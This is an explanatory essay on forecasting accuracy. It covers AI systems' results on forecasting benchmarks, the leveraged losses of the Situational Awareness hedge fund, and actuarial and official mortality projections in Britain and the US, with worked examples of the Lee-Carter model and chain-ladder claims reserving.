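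Language models have improved quickly at the kind of forecasting that tournaments measure. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems and people the same questions about future events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as AI systems moved ahead. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. A year earlier de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

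The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the programs' average score per question against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | Programs against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
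| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every program. The quality of the programs in a team also matters more than the number of programs, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

The evidence on trading is much thinner. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that did not depend on the market's direction. Alexander believes them. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. The Kalshi result would be strong evidence of skill if only a few people had tried, but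 if tens of thousands had, somebody would probably have succeeded by luck, and that person would be more likely than the others to talk about it.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* is better evidence because it describes a systematic test, in which an AI agent earned abnormal daily returns on shares. Even so, a model that matches superforecasters will be profitable only while its forecasts contain information that prices don't yet reflect.

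### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner traded on his own public forecast. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) could arrive far sooner than most people expected. He then started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million from investors. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund invested in companies that supply the AI boom, including the data-centre operator CoreWeave, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and SanDisk and the power supplier Bloom Energy. It puts the fund's peak assets at more than $20 billion, while AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) gives a figure of up to $45 billion.

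The fund reportedly held positions worth about four times its capital. At that ratio, a 16% fall in the positions costs 64% of the capital, and a 25% fall costs all of it. When AI shares dropped in July 2026, banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its listed shares to the hedge fund firm Citadel. On July 24, days before the sale became public, Aschenbrenner told investors that the drop made it a good time to put in more money.

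Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% after fees for the year to September. Together, the third-quarter loss and the gain for the year imply that the fund was up about 439% at the end of June, the return Stanciuc cites. An investor who put in $100 at the start of January had about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 at the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 three months later.

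The fund's gain and loss are both weak evidence about the accuracy of the essay. Aschenbrenner's forecast was about technology, and to profit from it he also had to be right that share prices did not yet reflect it. The large rise in the shares he bought suggests that they didn't in 2024. By the summer of 2026 many other investors held the same shares, so prices may have fully reflected his forecast or gone beyond it. The gain also overstates how right he was, because the fund used leverage. If it had kept its leverage at four times as prices rose, a gain of about 50% in its positions would have produced the 439%.

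Stanciuc blames the collapse on heavy borrowing and too little diversification, and thinks the forecast may well be correct. Without leverage, the fund would have lost about 16% from the same fall in prices, and no bank could have forced it to sell. But in his letter of July 24, Aschenbrenner also forecast near-term prices, and the fund could not hold its positions long enough to benefit if that forecast came true.

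Within about a week of the forced sale, the fund resumed investing with a $400 million bet. Aschenbrenner told investors that he would take more care to avoid catastrophic losses. The results to September exclude the October fall in AI shares and the November stock-market listing of Anthropic, which had been the fund's largest private investment. By December 4, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

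## Actuaries compared with official projections

Trading firms keep their forecasts private, but actuaries publish many of theirs, and governments forecast some of the same quantities. The most useful one to compare is the death rate, which determines how much pension funds, life insurers and state pensions will pay out.

Actuaries make many official projections themselves. The Office of the Chief Actuary projects the finances of Social Security, the US state pension. According to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament in 2004, the Government Actuary produced the official British population projection, and the Government Actuary's department still reviews the mortality assumptions. British actuaries also use death rates from the national statistics office, and the US Society of Actuaries uses death rates from Social Security.

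### Extending a trend

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the best-known statistical method in 1992. It describes the death rate m at age x in year t as

ln m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t).

Here a(x) is the typical level for each age, k(t) is a single trend over time, and b(x) is how strongly each age follows that trend. If 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, b is 0.01 at that age and k falls by 1.5 a year, their death rate falls by about 1.5% a year and reaches 1.48% after 20 years. At an age where b is 0.005, the death rate falls half as fast. The forecaster estimates all three from past deaths and assumes that k will keep falling at its average pace.

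Goss (2017), in *Declining Mortality (Increasing Longevity)*, written when he was Social Security's chief actuary, objects that the method never lets progress slow down and keeps the differences between ages fixed. The pace has in fact varied a great deal. The Social Security Administration gives these figures for Americans aged 65 and over:

| Period | Average yearly fall in the death rate |
|---|---|
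| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

Actuarial bodies therefore add judgement. The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), which belongs to the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, starts from the current rate of mortality improvement and moves gradually towards a long-term rate, which users must choose. A common choice is 1.5% a year. The Society of Actuaries and Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) use similar methods but set the long-term rate for their standard projections. The ONS now uses 1.1%, according to its *National population projections, mortality assumptions* (2026). Over 25 years, an improvement of 1.5% a year lowers death rates by 31%, and one of 1.1% lowers them by 24%.

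### The British record

Actuaries and statistical agencies in Britain made the same mistakes at the same time. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), from the Government Actuary's Department, reports that both underestimated improvements in mortality from the 1980s to the 2000s, especially for men, as better treatment of heart disease cut deaths at older ages. These improvements slowed sharply around 2011, and both groups' assumptions then became too optimistic.

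The Office for National Statistics found that its projections of life expectancy at birth 20 years ahead were, on average, 1.5 years too low for women and 2.5 years too low for men. Its projections since 2010 have been too high. According to the Government Actuary's Department's *2022-based population projections*, the office assumed a long-term mortality improvement rate of 1.2% a year until its 2022-based projections, although improvements had fallen short of that for more than ten years. Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reports that babies born in 2023 can now expect to live about five and a half years less than the office projected in 2010. Both figures are forecasts, and nobody will know for decades which is closer.

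The CMI has also lowered its forecasts. It reports that life expectancy at 65 has fallen in most versions of its standard model since the 2015 one, typically because the model projected slower improvement in mortality. The CMI updates its model almost every year, so it can correct a mistake sooner than an office that revises its assumptions every two years. But a model that follows new data closely will also follow temporary changes.

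These records don't show which forecaster is more accurate. CMI users choose the long-term rate, so there is no single CMI forecast to score. The CMI's published life expectancies are also for members of pension schemes, who live longer than the general population. The records do show that actuaries did not foresee the slowdown, even with money at stake.

### The dispute over Social Security's forecasts

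Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared the agency's forecasts with outcomes. They report that nobody had done this systematically before, although the agency had been forecasting since 1942. Until about 2000, its financial forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. After that, nearly all the errors made the trust funds that pay the pensions look healthier than they were.

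Part of the problem was that retired people lived longer than the agency expected. In 2005 it forecast that life expectancy for 65-year-old men would be 16.6 years in 2010, but it was 17.9. Kashin and colleagues estimate that this error alone meant 151,000 more male pensioners than expected. The agency was also overconfident. It publishes a low-cost and a high-cost scenario with each forecast, and only one of its 29 ranges for men's life expectancy at 65 contained the outcome.

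Kashin and colleagues blame a method that required up to 210 separate judgements about how fast death rates would fall. They also accuse the agency of ignoring outside advisers who recommended assuming a faster fall. A companion paper by Kashin, King and Soneji, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), describes the agency's statistical methods as "antiquated".

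The agency replied in May 2015 that nobody can predict turning points in mortality. Its short-term projections extend the recent trend from data about four years old, so they were too high after the rapid gains of 1968 to 1982 and too low after the slow years that followed. It also objected to the critics' data, in which life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.4 years more between 1982 and 2010 than in the agency's own Medicare records.

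The difference in data explains less than 0.4 of the 1.3-year error for men, and Kashin and colleagues found no important differences when they repeated their analysis with the agency's data. The argument about turning points is stronger, but it explains only why the forecasts were wrong, not why the agency's ranges were too narrow. A forecaster who knows that improvement has switched between almost nothing and nearly 2% a year should publish wide ranges.

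The Social Security Administration also points to some very accurate long-range forecasts. In an earlier reply, it said that its 1983 projection of life expectancy at 65 in 2010, for both sexes combined, was 18.8 years, and that its later estimate was 18.7. Goss adds that the 1982 projection for 2013 was 19.0 years and the outcome was 19.1. These forecasts were accurate partly because errors cancelled out. The 1982 projection was much too high for the 1980s and 1990s, and underestimates for men offset overestimates for women.

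Later data supported the agency over its critics on life expectancy. *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security* (Meyerson, 2015) notes that the critics and several outside panels expected life expectancy to rise faster than the agency assumed. After 2009, however, mortality at older ages improved less than even the agency had expected, and death rates among people under 65 rose. Alicia Munnell, who chaired a panel that recommended a faster rate of improvement in 2015, later said she was glad the trustees had not adopted it.

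The Society of Actuaries (2015) also found that longevity was rising more slowly than earlier data had indicated, only a year after it issued a new projection scale for pension plans. It lowered its projections again after US death rates rose 1.2% in a single year (Society of Actuaries, 2017).

Kashin and colleagues also claim that the errors undermine the agency's estimates of what proposed laws would do. They note that 42% of its assessments since 2000 predicted effects smaller than its average forecast error. This comparison is misleading because the agency estimates a law's effect by subtracting one forecast from another, which largely cancels an error in the forecast under current law. Suppose the agency expects pensions to cost 13% of wages and they actually cost 14%. It would estimate that a 10% cut in pensions saves 1.3% of wages, when the true saving would be 1.4%. The error in the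 estimated saving is 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the error in the forecast.

The critics' complaint that the agency did not review its own forecasts is harder to answer. A critique from the Mercatus Center, a research centre, notes that most pension plans regularly compare their results with each assumption, but the agency did not. In the Mercatus Center's *The Social Security Trustees' Projection Process*, even a serving Social Security trustee called the critics' factual observations essentially correct, but rejected many of their conclusions.

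### Who pays for a wrong forecast

A company that sells annuities pays its customers an income for life, so it loses money if they live longer than it forecast. A life insurer loses money if its customers die sooner than forecast, because it collects fewer premiums and pays claims earlier. Suppose a company used the 2005 forecast to sell 65-year-old men an income of $10,000 a year and earned 4% interest. If it assumed that every customer would live exactly the forecast 16.6 years, it would set aside about $119,600 for each. If they lived 17.9 years, it would need about $126,100 each and be about 5% short.

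Annuity sellers also face adverse selection, since people who expect to live long have more reason to buy. An insurer that set prices from a perfect forecast for the whole population could still lose money. According to the CMI, between 2001 and 2020 death rates at ages 65 to 89 fell about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the less deprived areas of England and Wales than in the more deprived ones. Pension scheme members and insurance customers tend to come from the less deprived areas, so the CMI lets users of its model add to the starting rate of mortality improvement.

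No rival makes money by finding an error in an official projection, and taxpayers and pensioners pay for the error later. The British government has promised about £1.3 trillion in public service pensions, and *Calibrating tomorrow* warns that a small change in assumed mortality improvement can shift that figure by billions.

An official forecaster may still have an interest in predicting short lives, because they make a state pension look affordable. Social Security's forecasts after 2000 erred in this direction, but this is weak evidence of political influence, because an honest extension of the slow trend before 2000 would have erred in the same way. The agency notes that its chief actuary must certify the assumptions and that two of the six trustees represent the public and come from different parties. The financial effect of the dispute was modest. Meyerson reports that raising the assumed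 long-term improvement in mortality by about half would exhaust the trust funds in 2032 instead of 2033.

### Forecasting deaths in the pandemic

COVID-19 provided the largest public test of short-term death forecasts. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from dozens of research groups and combined them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 of the models. About two-thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline, and the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead.

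Deaths usually follow infection by several weeks, so a forecast of next week's deaths mostly concerns people who are already infected. A forecast for 20 weeks ahead depends on what people and governments do in the meantime, which may depend on the forecast. A prediction of many deaths can prevent some of those deaths by leading people to stay at home.

Insurers and pension funds needed to know how long death rates would stay high. The CMI at first gave the deaths of 2020 and 2021 no weight in its model. According to Actuarial Post, it then proposed a weight of 25% for 2022, when mortality in England and Wales was still 6% above its 2019 level. Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows half year drop in cohort life expectancy* reports that the resulting model cut life expectancy by about half a year. By giving 2022 some weight, the CMI was in effect forecasting that some of the excess mortality would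 last.

Death rates then fell faster than that:

| Year | Mortality in England and Wales compared with the 2015–2019 average |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% higher |
| 2021 | 4% higher |
| 2022 | 1% higher |
| 2023 | about the same |
| 2024 | 4% lower |
| 2025 | 6% lower |

The CMI changed its method in its 2024 model, which raised projected life expectancy at 65 by about three months for men and two weeks for women, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *CMI consults on significant changes to mortality projections model* (2025). The 2025 model added another eight weeks for men and six for women.

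The table makes the recovery look better than it was, because death rates would probably have fallen without the pandemic. The consultancy Barnett Waddingham compared actual deaths in 2025 with the CMI's last model from before the pandemic. Mortality was 9% higher than projected at ages 20 to 59, and also higher at ages 60 to 100. When the firm applied the CMI's 2024 methods to data up to 2019, the projection for older people matched the outcome. This is weaker evidence for the new methods than it appears, because the CMI designed them after seeing most of the pandemic and its aftermath.

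The difference between age groups matters to companies that sell both life insurance and annuities, because they hope a gain on one will offset a loss on the other. If deaths among younger customers exceed the forecast while deaths among retired customers match it, the company loses on life insurance and gains nothing on annuities.

Official forecasters also had to decide how much of the pandemic to project forward. The Office for National Statistics made a small adjustment in its 2022-based projections so that short-term COVID-19 deaths would not distort the forecast. It made no adjustment in the next set because death rates had mostly returned to their earlier path. In the US, the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2024) declined to issue a new scale that year because it had too little post-pandemic data. It continued to measure excess deaths against its 2021 scale.

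Forecasts for 2026 can be only partly checked so far. By mid-April, mortality in England and Wales was 2% lower than a year earlier, according to *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages* (Daneel, Bale and colleagues, 2026). If that lasted all year, the next CMI model would put life expectancy at 65 about 1% higher. Andrew Hunt of the reinsurer Pacific Life Re expected faster improvement among retired people, partly because fewer were dying of dementia than before the pandemic. Hunt expected only modest gains at ages 45 to 65 until weight-loss drugs became widely used, because deaths from heart and liver disease were still high in that group.

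### Claims reserves

Insurers forecast the cost of accidents that have already happened and set aside money, called a claims reserve, for the part they have not yet paid. US property and casualty insurers must report ten years of estimates and payments in Schedule P of their annual accounts, so anyone can compare the original estimate with the later cost.

Actuaries arrange the payments in a triangle. In this invented example, the figures are total payments to date in millions of dollars:

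| Year of accident | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 2024 | 60 | 96 | ? |
| 2025 | 70 | ? | ? |

The most common method, called the chain ladder, assumes that later years will develop like earlier ones. Total payments for 2023 and 2024 together grew from $110 million to $176 million between the first and second years, a factor of 1.6. Total payments for 2023 then grew from 80 to 100, a factor of 1.25. If all claims are settled within three years, the method predicts a final cost of 96 × 1.25 = 120 for 2024 and 70 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 140 for 2025. The insurer has already paid 96 and 70, so it needs a reserve of 24 + 70 = $94 million.

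A small change in payments can noticeably change the estimate. If the payments for 2023 had reached 104 instead of 100, the last factor would be 1.3 and the reserve $104.4 million, which is 11% higher. The method also goes wrong when the insurer changes how quickly it pays. If a new computer system sped up payments so that the $70 million paid for 2025 was already 62.5% of the final cost, instead of the usual 50%, the insurer would need only $42 million for that year, but the method would still estimate $70 million.

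### Mistakes and motives

Reserve errors follow a cycle. When competition pushes prices down, insurers tend to set aside too little, and when prices are high they tend to set aside too much. One cause is that actuaries often estimate the newest claims, which have few payments so far, by multiplying premiums by an expected loss ratio. If an insurer expects claims of 70% of premiums and cuts a $100 premium to $80 for the same risk, the formula predicts claims of $56, although they will still be $70.

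A working party of British actuaries found in *The Cycle Survival Kit* (Line and colleagues, 2003) that claims from years with low prices also take longer to develop, so the chain ladder method underestimates them too. Both errors can occur without any intention to mislead.

Managers have reasons, however, to prefer a lower or a higher reserve. If the insurer in the example makes $10 million a year in profit, cutting the reserve by 5% adds $4.7 million before tax. A higher reserve lowers taxable profit and may help justify a price increase.

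Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, found that financially weak insurers underestimated their reserves relative to others. This is consistent with manipulation, but an insurer may also become weak because it honestly underestimates its claims and charges too little. Grace and Leverty (2010), in *Political Cost Incentives for Managing the Property-Liability Insurer Loss Reserve*, found that insurers overstated reserves where regulators controlled prices strictly. Bad forecasting alone would not obviously produce that pattern, so managers' interests probably explain part of the error, in addition to the cycle.

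*Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2015) tested standard actuarial methods on 200 triangles from Schedule P whose final costs were already known. When the data included insurers' own estimates of open claims, the usual method produced ranges that were too narrow. When the data included only payments, its estimates tended to be too high.

Mortality actuaries have also compared methods. The CMI and Society of Actuaries' *Fitting UK and US mortality projection models to each other's data* (2022) applied each body's model to both countries. The American model gave longer lives at most ages, mainly because it projected lower death rates among older people. The comparison shows how much projections depend on the choice of model, but it could not identify the more accurate model because the deaths needed to test them had not yet happened.
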